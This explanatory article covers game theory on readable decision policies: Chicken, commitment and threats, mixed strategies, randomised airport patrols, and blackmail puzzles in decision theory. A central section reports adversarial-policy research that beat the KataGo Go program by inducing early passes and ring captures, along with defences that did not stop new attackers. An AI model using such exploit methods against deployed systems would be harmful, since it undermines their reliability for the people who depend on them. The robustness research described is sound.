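# How a publicly known decision policy can invite escalation: commitment, credibility and bargaining against opponents who can read one's rules

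## What it means for a rival to know one's decision rule

A decision policy, or decision rule, specifies which action to take in each situation, including in response to what rivals do. A government has one if it has decided in advance which attacks it would answer with force. So do a trade union whose members have told its negotiators the lowest wage they may accept and a computer program that bids in an auction. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, calls such a rule a "strategy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a strategy as a "program of play" with an answer to every strategy the other players might use. This is broader than the everyday sense of the word, in which a strategy may cover only the expected course of events.

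A policy is readable when rivals know it accurately enough to predict what its owner will do in new situations. People have mostly had to infer one another's policies from speeches, habits and past quarrels. With AI agents, other agents can in theory read the code they run on, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems deal with one another. A rival who knows the rule can predict the response to each move before choosing one. Sometimes the rival backs off. At other times the rival finds a situation in which the rule leads its owner to yield, and applies pressure there. The conflict then escalates, meaning that it moves to a more destructive or more dangerous level, whether by someone's choice or automatically.

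### The game of Chicken

Two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each driver can press on or yield. Each does best by pressing on while the other yields, and both do worst if both press on. This is the game of Chicken, a standard model of a standoff. In the version below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to Row, the driver who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to Column, the driver who picks the column.

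| | Column yields | Column presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row presses** | 3, 1 | −6, −6 |

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the other side does. If Column presses, Row's best response is to yield, for 1 instead of −6. If Column yields, Row's best response is to press, for 3 instead of 2. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only their own strategy. The table has two, one where Row presses and Column yields, and one where the roles are reversed. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium because either driver could gain 1 by pressing, nor is mutual pressing, because either could gain 7 by yielding.

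There is a third equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. Suppose Column presses with probability p. Then Row expects

- from pressing: −6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 9p
- from yielding: 1p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

Row is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires 8p = 1. So Column presses with probability 1/8, and by symmetry so does Row. Each expects 2 − 1/8 = 1.875, and they collide once in 64 meetings on average. Both would prefer a reliable 2 from mutual yielding, but neither can count on the other to give up the extra point from pressing against a player who yields.

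The economist Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual argument for looking at Nash equilibria: if everybody believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would have reason to depart from it, so the belief could not last. This argument does not show which of the three equilibria to expect. In Myerson's example, which closely resembles Chicken, two people may each claim an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if both claim it. If both expect the first person to claim and the second to defer, that expectation is enough to make the asset the first person's property. If they have no such understanding, each claims with probability 99/100 and expects to gain nothing, because the expected losses from clashes cancel the expected gains. (Collisions are rare in the bridge game because the players would lose so much in one.) The payoff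 table is the same in every equilibrium, so how well each player does depends on what the players expect of each other, and a readable policy acts on those expectations.

### Threats, promises and commitments

Now suppose Column moves first and Row replies after seeing the move. Row needs a rule with one reply for each of Column's two possible moves, and there are only four such rules. Suppose also that Column has read Row's rule and is certain that Row will follow it.

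| Row's rule | Column's best response | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | Press | 1 | 3 |
| Always press | Yield | 3 | 1 |
| Do the opposite of Column | Press | 1 | 3 |
| Do the same as Column | Yield | 2 | 2 |

A sensible, flexible driver does the opposite of Column, since that is always the best response. Against a rival who can read it, however, Row does no better with this rule than by always yielding. The two rules that serve Row better both require Row, if Column does not yield, to drive into a collision worth −6 when yielding would have brought 1.

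An undertaking of that kind is a threat. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) defines a threat as an assertion that one will respond to an event in a way one would plainly prefer not to when it happens. He prefers the word "warning" when the speaker would want to act anyway. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, while telling him that one will shoot is a threat. A promise also commits one to act against one's later interest, but in a way the other side welcomes. The rule of doing the same as Column contains both a threat and a promise, since Row also yields when Column yields, and so gets 2 when pressing would have brought 3.

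A threat usually needs to come with a promise not to punish the other side if it complies. Myerson (2018) observes in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that someone who expects punishment whatever they do has no reason to behave. This problem does not arise in Chicken, because Row cannot inflict a collision on a driver who has already yielded, but a state with missiles can still punish a neighbour that has complied.

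Credibility is the degree to which others expect a threat or promise to be carried out. Schelling argued that a threat can be credible even if it would hurt the party making it as much as the party threatened, or more. An older view held the opposite, and *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev 2014), a set of university lecture notes, tries to disprove it again. In the table above, both drivers lose the same amount in a collision, yet Row's threat works if Column believes it. It would still work if Row lost 60 and Column lost 6. Schelling does concede something to the older view once mistakes are possible. If there is one chance in twenty that Column presses anyway, a Row who is sure to press expects 2.55 when it would lose 6 in a collision, and −0.15 when it would lose 60. The size of one's own loss doesn't affect whether a believed threat succeeds against a rival who calculates correctly,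 but it matters a great deal in deciding whether to make the threat.

On Schelling's account, a stated policy becomes believable through commitment, a step that removes or penalises one's own later options so that one will act as stated even when it hurts. Row could disable the steering wheel or arrange to forfeit something on yielding. If Column presses, Row's payoff from yielding is 7 higher than from pressing, so the forfeit must exceed 7 to make pressing Row's best response.

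The philosopher Andreou describes a puzzle about this in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Committing to an option seems redundant if one already prefers it and irrational if one does not. The four rules show where this dilemma goes wrong for conflicts. Row gains from being committed to a collision because of what Column does on learning of the commitment, and if all goes well the collision never happens.

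### Predictable, readable, bound, and provably bound

The word "known", applied to a policy, covers several conditions that can occur separately, and much confusion about deterrence comes from failing to distinguish them.

An agent is predictable if others can forecast its actions. A driver who has yielded at the same bridge every morning for a year is predictable there, but others may not know what the driver would do with an injured passenger in the back seat. Someone who can read the driver's rule also knows what it prescribes in that case. Knowing a rule does not always make the action predictable, however, because the rule may involve chance. In the third equilibrium of Chicken, Column can know that Row's policy is to press at random one time in eight and still not know whether Row will press tomorrow.

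A rival can understand an announced rule without believing that its owner is bound by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory gives the example of a landowner who wants to buy the plot next door and announces that he will build a foul-smelling sewage plant on the boundary unless the neighbour sells. The neighbour understands the threat but ignores it, since the plant would spoil the landowner's property as well. The landowner then signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, with a clause that releases him if he manages to enlarge his plot. He will now build unless the neighbour sells, so the neighbour has reason to sell. Before the contract, the landowner's actual policy was to threaten and then do nothing, and the neighbour read that policy correctly. Similarly, a rival who accurately reads a published rule that its owner can amend overnight takes the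 likelihood of amendment into account.

One can also be bound without being able to show it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will answer any nuclear attack by destroying the world. Because the machine is kept secret, it fails to deter the attack that sets it off. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives another example, in which two people bargain by post in a society where a certain oath is absolutely binding once signed. Each may sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible positions and unable to make a sale.

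In Chicken, Row gains from disabling the steering wheel only if Column sees it happen. Suppose Row does it in secret and Column goes on pressing with probability 1/8. Row's expected payoff is 3 − 9/8 = 1.875, the same as with a working wheel. If Column sees the wheel come off, Column yields and Row gets 3, a gain of 1.125 that comes entirely from being seen. For the same reason, acting earlier does not help by itself. If one firm settles its advertising campaign months before a competitor, but the competitor does not know what it has settled, the two are in the same position as firms that choose at the same moment. In game theory, the leader is the side that fixes its strategy first *and is observed*, and the follower is the side that then chooses its best response.

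Some kinds of commitment are harder to prove to a rival than others. Andreou distinguishes devices that penalise or remove alternatives from resoluteness, the willingness to stick to a plan that conflicts with one's present preferences. If rational agents can be resolute, they may not need such devices to keep themselves to a plan. But a rival can check a contract much more easily than it can check whether someone is resolute.

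### Strength through lost options

In a decision that involves nobody else, an extra option can never make a person worse off, because the person can ignore it. Schelling saw that in bargaining it can. He recalled in 1993 (Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*) that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding treatise of game theory, though he had not read the treatise. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice, before he wrote it down. In both the 1956 essay and the 1960 book, he wrote that the power to constrain an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself", and that weakness in bargaining is often strength.

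His example is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. If both sides know that the buyer would go higher, no price between those two is a natural stopping place, because whoever holds out for it would have accepted worse terms. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He has given up the option of paying between $16,000 and $20,000 and can truthfully say so. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than no sale must accept it.

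The same logic explains some other institutions. Under a secret ballot, voters cannot prove how they voted, which removes most of the reason to bribe or intimidate them. Schelling also mentions an old English law that made it a grave offence to buy off coastal pirates. Pirates would expect to collect little from people who dared not pay, which explains a law that otherwise seems cruel to the victims.

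Schelling claimed only that such tactics are valid in certain circumstances, and he described how they can fail. A bargainer may commit to a position that demands more than the other side can concede. Both sides may commit themselves at the same time. A bargainer may also gain nothing by giving up options if the other side cannot see the sacrifice or does not understand it.

A threat can deter only adversaries who know about it. Myerson argues that they must also understand a deterrent strategy well enough to judge whether its owner has followed it, because if the terms are vague, the owner can avoid a reply that would harm itself by denying that the terms required it. But an adversary who understands the terms in detail can also work around them. Schelling's essay describes two ways to do this. Someone under threat can break a forbidden act into steps, each too small to set off a large retaliation,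 or can commit to the act before the threat is made, so that the threatener can only bring about a disaster for both.

Rivals can exploit generous rules in the same way. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", and note that others can adapt to an agent's inflexible cooperative course and exploit it. One of their examples is the American restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose standing offer of unlimited shrimp has been partly blamed for its bankruptcy. They add that the ability to commit, used carefully, generally strengthens the party that has it, so simply staying flexible is not the remedy. The bridge example supports this, since the flexible driver ends up with 1. It is hard to tell in advance when a rule that everyone can read will deter rivals, and when it will show them where to press or give them a reason to commit first.

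## When being predictable costs something and when it does not

A rival's gain from knowing a rule depends on the game and the kind of rule. This gain is easiest to calculate in a zero-sum game, where one side wins whatever the other loses.

### Announcing a mixed strategy

In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each lay down a coin at the same moment. Row wins a point if the coins show the same side, and Column wins one if they differ.

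| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Neither player can settle on heads or on tails, because a rival who expected it would win every round. Both need a mixed strategy, which picks among actions with fixed probabilities. Suppose Row shows heads with probability q, and Column knows q. Then Column expects

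- from heads: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q
- from tails: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

If q is 1/2, Column averages zero points whether it shows heads or tails, so it gains nothing from knowing the rule. If Row shows heads 60% of the time, Column can show tails in every round and win an average of 0.2 points a round. Column wins more the further q is from 1/2, up to one point a round if Row always shows the same side.

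Row loses nothing from the bias as long as Column is unaware of it. If Column tosses a fair coin, Row breaks even whatever the value of q. Column also takes a risk in exploiting the bias, because always showing tails is a bias too. If Row notices, Row can switch to tails and win every round.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that safe strategies of this kind exist in every zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of actions. By his minimax theorem, each such game has a value, v. Row has a mixed strategy that wins at least v on average whatever Column does, and Column has one that keeps Row from winning more than v on average. Row's guarantee holds even if Column has read the strategy, so Row can announce it without loss. Only the outcome of each draw has to stay secret. In matching pennies, where v is zero, a Column who sees Row's coin before choosing wins every round.

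### Attackers against a frozen Go program

The theorem guarantees that a safe strategy exists, but players may be unable to find it in a large game. The board game Go is zero-sum, and both players see the whole board, so a perfect player would not need to randomise and could publish its program without letting an opponent exploit it. But Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for anyone to compute perfect play.

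The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves. An idealised version of this process converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game leaves a rival nothing to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how close a real program had come by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human player. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the value of the game a best response to it can win. Showing heads 60% of the time in matching pennies, for example, has an exploitability of 0.2. Nobody can calculate exploitability in Go, but a successful attack sets a lower bound on it.

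The researchers froze KataGo so that it could not learn during the attack. Their attacking program could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not inspect the numbers inside it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used this network to predict KataGo's replies, even in positions that had never arisen. It played many games against KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones.

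The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this attacker lost all its next 1,000 games. So they trained a second attacker against the patched program, which leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

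The second attacker, trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo, also beat the unpatched program. It won every game when KataGo did not search. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" a move (a measure of how much a program searches before it plays), which already makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, when one move takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

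Yet this attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. Like the Column who always shows tails, it has a strategy that works only against an opponent with one particular bias. People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

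Hiding the program would have been only a partial defence, because a rival who cannot read a rule may still study a similar one. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs which it had never had access to. Human players who had learned the method did much better and beat several other leading programs.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which a ring was forming. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was the developers' own, after more than twice as much of this training. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender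 took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which analyses small local patches of the board and combines the results, with a transformer, the type used in today's chatbots. The researchers trained new attackers against each finished program.

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
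| KataGo, December 2023 | Captures a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Captures a ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Captures a ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder, as the drop from 81% to 4% with more search suggests. But none of them stopped every new attacker, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which human players find easy to handle. In the nine-round contest between KataGo and its attackers, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Whichever side stopped learning lost to an opponent that had studied it. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest, among other remedies, a defender that keeps updating while its attackers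 learn.

Go programs have changed since these experiments. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a network that mixes the two designs and reduces the ring attack's success from 70% to 24%. The test used 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the result concerns the old attack, which other defences had also stopped. KataGo released transformer networks in mid-2026, and they misread complicated fights less often, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. Given how the earlier transformer fared, the new design alone probably does not protect KataGo from an attacker trained against it.

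A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how much being able to read the program had helped. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He had a two-stone head start in each game, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report on the second game in the newspaper 羊城晚报, puts the value of that head start at about 17 points. Shin tried to protect it by avoiding fights. He won his two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo gained ground on him even in the games it lost. Pelrine, who knew one specific flaw, had been able to give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win.

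### Leaders who gain from being read

In a zero-sum game, a player whose strategy can be read by the opponent can at best lose nothing by it. In Chicken, where both sides want to avoid a collision, the player who is seen to press first gains. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) gives a general result for two-player games with a finite number of actions. If one player can commit to a mixed strategy before the other chooses, that player's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as their Nash equilibrium payoffs when both sides choose at once.

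The words "as a set" are needed because either version of the game may have several equilibria. The leader's lowest equilibrium payoff is at least as high as the lowest Nash payoff, and the leader's highest is at least as high as the highest Nash payoff. The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which a neutral party privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. In an earlier version, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) also state that the leader has only one equilibrium payoff in generic games, which are those without coincidental ties between payoffs. This payoff is therefore at least as high as the leader's payoff in every Nash equilibrium of the original game. In Chicken, the leader gets 3, while the three Nash equilibria give the same driver 3, 1.875 and 1.

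A player who commits first in Chicken can gain without pressing every time. Suppose Row publicly fixes a probability of pressing of 1/7, slightly above the 1/8 of the mixed equilibrium. Column then expects 3 − 9/7, about 1.71, from pressing and 2 − 1/7, about 1.86, from yielding, so Column yields. Row's average payoff rises from 1.875 to about 2.14, there are no collisions, and Column loses less than 0.02 compared with the mixed equilibrium. Row can get more by pressing every time, since Column still yields, but Column loses as much as Row gains from that change.

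The result holds only if the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, a leader who could commit only to heads or only to tails would lose every round. The follower must also be able to see the commitment; whether it can is discussed below under commitment devices. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. After the leader moves, the followers still have a game to play among themselves, and the leader may not be able to control which equilibrium they reach.

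A partial commitment can also be worse than none. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies a leader who can promise only to stay within some range of actions. If the available promises divide her actions into separate intervals, her payoff lies between what she would get by choosing at the same time as the follower and what she would get by committing fully. With other sets of promises, she can get less than the lowest payoff she would have received from choosing simultaneously.

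Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016) note in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* that, in games without ties, if the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. The leader then has no reason to switch, so Row still wants to press once Column has yielded. But a leader who commits to a mixture may well want to abandon it after seeing the reply. Police who randomise their patrols, for example, would rather send everyone to the place an attacker has just chosen.

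### Patrols that attackers can study

Airport police have to act as leaders because they set up their patrols first and attackers can watch before choosing a target. Suppose they have one patrol for two terminals. An attack on an unguarded terminal does 4 units of damage at Terminal A and 1 at Terminal B, and an attack on a guarded terminal does none.

| Share of days at A | Expected damage from attacking A | Expected damage from attacking B | Attacker's best result |
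|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Four days in five | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An even split is worse than keeping the patrol at A every day, because it leaves A, the more valuable terminal, unguarded too often. If the patrol is at A on four days in five, chosen at random, an attacker can watch for months, work out the probabilities exactly and still expect to do no more than 0.8 units of damage. A fixed rota of four days at A and one at B would guard each terminal just as often, but it would fail completely because the attacker could wait for the fifth day and strike A.

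Los Angeles International Airport adopted this approach in August 2007 with a program called ARMOR. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) explains that police cannot cover everything all the time, so adversaries can observe patterns in their patrols and exploit them. ARMOR treats the police as the leader and computes the best mixed strategy on the assumption that attackers will study it. It then draws random schedules for checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog patrols in the terminals. The underlying game is Bayesian, meaning that the police do not know which of several kinds of attacker, with different aims, they face (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*). Officers can occasionally adjust or override a schedule to suit local needs, but repeated changes in the same direction weaken the protection because a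 watcher can learn that habit too.

Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* describes a more sophisticated successor to the system, GUARDS, which the US Transportation Security Administration was evaluating for possible use at hundreds of airports. This record shows that a police force can work with a schedule designed on the assumption that attackers will study it. It is much weaker evidence that the schedules prevented attacks, because attacks on any one airport are rare and nobody can count the attacks that people considered and abandoned. In Go, by contrast, researchers could test the program against a determined attacker over thousands of games.

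The two cases also differ in what their designers had to know. ARMOR's designers could compute a good mixture from a fairly small list of targets and estimates of what each was worth to an attacker. If those estimates are wrong, the probabilities will be wrong too, and a patient attacker may find the terminal where they are too low.

### The agent that always makes the best reply

The flexible driver in Chicken, who gets only 1 against a rival who has read the rule, makes the best reply every time.

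A rival learns different things from reading a fixed action than from reading a reactive rule. If Column knows that Row will press whatever happens, it can only choose the less bad reply. If Row follows a known reactive rule, Column knows how Row will respond to each move and can choose the result it likes best. Column gets 3 for pressing and 1 for yielding if Row does the opposite of Column, and −6 for pressing and 2 for yielding if Row does the same.

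A reactive rule is therefore not weak in itself, and it can even leave some replies to chance, as rules for answering small provocations sometimes do. The best-responder is exposed because its replies depend only on its own payoffs at the moment of replying, so it punishes an unwelcome move only when punishing happens to suit it. By always adapting, it lets the rival become the leader, and the rival gains all the advantages that von Stengel and Zamir proved for leaders.

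Rivals can predict such an agent's replies without seeing its code or a published policy, as long as they know its payoffs and are fairly confident that it is rational. Suppose Column thinks that Row makes the best reply with probability r and otherwise presses whatever Column does. Column gets 1 from yielding in either case and an expected 3r − 6(1 − r), or 9r − 6, from pressing, so it should press only if r is above 7/9, about 78%. If Column's payoff from a collision were −60 instead of −6, the threshold would be about 97%. A best-responder is therefore safest against rivals that have a lot to lose and some doubt that it is rational.

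Being known as a best-responder harms an agent only in some games. Two friends who want to meet lose nothing if one of them always goes where the other has said he will be. In matching pennies, a player who sees the other's coin and makes the best reply wins every round. A shop that waits for its competitor's price can undercut it. The harm arises when the rival, knowing that the agent will adapt, profits most from the opening move that the agent least wants to face.

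More skill would help KataGo but not this driver. KataGo lost because some of its replies were errors, and an opponent would gain nothing by predicting the moves of a program that played perfectly. The driver's replies are already perfect, so greater accuracy only makes them easier to predict.

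## Threats against agents known to give in

An agent that always makes the best reply gives in to any threat it believes if giving in would hurt less than the punishment. This makes it an attractive target, but whether anyone threatens it depends on what the threatener could gain and what they would lose by carrying out the threat.

### The threatener's calculation

Suppose a threat brings the threatener 4 if the victim concedes, and carrying it out after a refusal costs the threatener 3. Making no threat brings 0. If the victim concedes with probability p, a threatener who is bound to carry out the threat expects

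4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3

This is above zero only if p is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. In general, if success brings G and carrying out the threat costs C, the chance of concession must exceed C/(G + C). A victim who is known always to concede is worth 4 to anyone who makes the threat. Threatening a victim who is known never to concede loses 3, so there is no motive to do it. (A victim can ignore a threatener who is not bound, as the neighbour ignored the landowner's talk of a sewage plant.)

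Suppose a victim loses 4 by conceding to a threat and 10 by refusing and being punished. Once a threatener who is bound to punish refusal has made the threat, the victim loses 6 less by conceding. But the victim's policy also affects how many threats arrive. Refusal is the better policy if refusers attract fewer than two-fifths as many threats as conceders. That fraction is the size of the demand divided by the size of the punishment, so when the demand is much smaller than the punishment, refusal is better only if it prevents nearly every threat.

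A policy of refusing may not deter every threat. A threatener that committed itself before learning the victim's policy will go ahead even against a refuser. It may have committed early so that a refusal could not deter it, which can start a race between threateners and refusers to commit first. A threatener may also misread the victim. If it puts the chance of concession at one half when the victim will in fact refuse, it expects to gain 0.5 and makes the threat, and both sides lose.

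Some threateners also like doing harm. If carrying out the threat brings a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 3, the threatener expects 4p + (1 − p), which is positive whatever the victim's policy. A threatener who wants to frighten later victims may be in a similar position, since punishing one refuser can make the next victim give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion is likely, notes that such signalling effects can work in both directions. The victim may also refuse in order to discourage later threats.

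### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

The philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined people who are transparent, meaning they cannot deceive one another about how they are inclined to act, and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them then becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who carries out threats even when doing so is against their own interests. Everyone believes this person's threats and gives in. The threat-fulfiller can demand the largest share of any joint project, or even enslave the others by threatening to destroy everybody.

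Parfit's answer is to become a "threat-ignorer", who disregards threats even if this leaves him worse off. Once others can see that he has this disposition, a threat-fulfiller has no reason to threaten him, since the threat-fulfiller would only have to carry out the threat and leave himself worse off.

In Parfit's example, two people share a desert island, and one forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow it up with a bomb. Killing the master would not help, since the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The slave manages to turn himself into a threat-ignorer, in a way the master can see, and the slavery ends. Parfit remarks that the master had foolishly failed to threaten that he would ignore any such change. If he had made that threat, he would have committed himself before the slave did, and becoming a threat-ignorer would not have saved the slave.

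Then, by bad luck, the master forgets for a moment that the slave has changed, and threatens to blow up the island unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave refuses, and both men die. Parfit holds that it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer, because the risk was small and the likely benefit great, but that it was irrational to refuse to give up the coconut, because refusing was disastrous for him and better for no one. Parfit thinks that even if it is useful to believe that one should ignore threats, this does not show that the belief is true, just as a reward for believing that the Earth is flat would not make it flat.

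### Blackmail by a good predictor

Decision theorists have debated the same puzzle using blackmailers who can predict their victims. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

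Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, evaluates an action by what it would cause. When the letter arrives, the program is already running, and paying causes a loss of $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, so an agent who follows this theory pays. The blackmailer knows this and sends the letter. The same agent would gladly have paid beforehand to bind itself to refuse.

Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement, the agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible answer. The blackmailer's prediction also depends on that procedure. If the answer is to pay, she almost certainly sends the letter and the agent loses $1,000, but if the answer is to refuse, she almost certainly doesn't send one. The agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

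Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer rarely mistakes a refuser for someone who would pay. If she makes this mistake with 0.09% of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 demanded. Above 0.1%, which is again the demand divided by the punishment, paying is the better policy and the functional agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent pays, evidently a slip for 0.11%.)

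Updateless decision theory also recommends refusal, but for a different reason. An updateless agent chooses a policy that gives an action for every observation it might make, before it takes account of what it has actually observed. It then takes the action that the policy gives for its situation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates this with a researcher who can read the code of a wealthy trading program. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program at least $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. "Refuse if the virus appears" is the better policy, because a researcher who foresees refusal never releases the virus. The updateless agent adopts that policy and keeps to it even if the virus does appear. With these figures, refusal is better as long as refusers face less than two-thirds as many attacks as conceders, which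 leaves room for many more mistakes than in the first case.

Choosing policies in advance does not help if the rival read the code first. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail", the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself. A causal agent reasons that nothing it does now can change the researcher's copy. If the researcher expects payment, he will attack whatever the agent does now, and the agent would then rather be free to pay. So it leaves its code unchanged, and it could even be willing to spend $49 million to avoid a change that would make it refuse. An updateless agent that still compares policies only by what they cause also pays. It refuses only if it treats its decision as also determining what the copy does, since both run the same procedure.

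Some agents can be exploited without a threat in the ordinary sense. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news. In their example, termites would cost a homeowner $1,000,000. A sender who knows whether the house has termites writes to the owner that exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. Paying has no effect on whether there are termites, but an evidential agent pays because doing so would be a sign that there are none. A sender who can predict this agent can therefore collect $1,000 whenever the house has no termites.

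### Whether to refuse after the letter arrives

Many philosophers think that refusal is plainly wrong once the threat is real. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee's report on the paper, Schwarz supposes that paying $1 once would save someone from ruin. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but fallible, and the victim is certain never to be in such a position again, so refusing could not discourage anyone. He argues that the rarity of blackmail against people who refuse is irrelevant, because this victim has already been blackmailed.

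In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and taking the right box costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. An agent who follows functional decision theory takes the left box and burns to death, because agents who choose left in this situation almost always find that box empty. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must tell people who are certain of each action's result to take the action with the best result.

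Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated some resistance, and replied that an agent who would pay on seeing the letter gets more letters, and that a refuser who receives one still has no wish to become a payer, given how it weighs its options. Soares and Fallenstein add that the refuser acts as if it could not tell whether the virus is real or only part of the researcher's prediction. If it is part of the prediction, refusing prevents the real virus. This explains why refusers seldom find themselves in Schwarz's example, but it does not help those who do, and Schwarz specifies that his victim is one of them.

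His example also requires a blackmailer who almost never misjudges who will refuse. If ruin would cost the victim $1,000,000, a functional agent refuses to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly sends letters to fewer than one in a million refusers. No human is that accurate, so the agent would pay any human blackmailer.

It is also unclear which kinds of prediction count. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what would follow if a procedure gave a different answer from the one it actually gives. MacAskill points out that someone could predict a choice without modelling the procedure, for example by knowing that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. On the most natural reading of the theory, the functional agent would treat this as a correlation and act like a causal agent. By the same reasoning, it would pay a blackmailer who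 picks victims by nationality. Its refusal therefore protects it much less against rivals who rely on statistics than against those who read its rule.

Much of the disagreement arises because the parties are judging different things. MacAskill separates the assessment of acts from the assessment of characters and decision procedures, and Schwarz accepts that an engineer might reasonably ask which rule would serve an agent best over its lifetime. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the debate as stuck and proposes treating such theories as accounts of commitment. That seems right for analysing conflict. The parties largely agree that it helps to be known as a refuser, and a rival cares only whether the agent would refuse, even if refusing would be irrational. If Schwarz's argument would win an agent over when the letter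 came, the agent is a conceder, and a good predictor will treat it as one.

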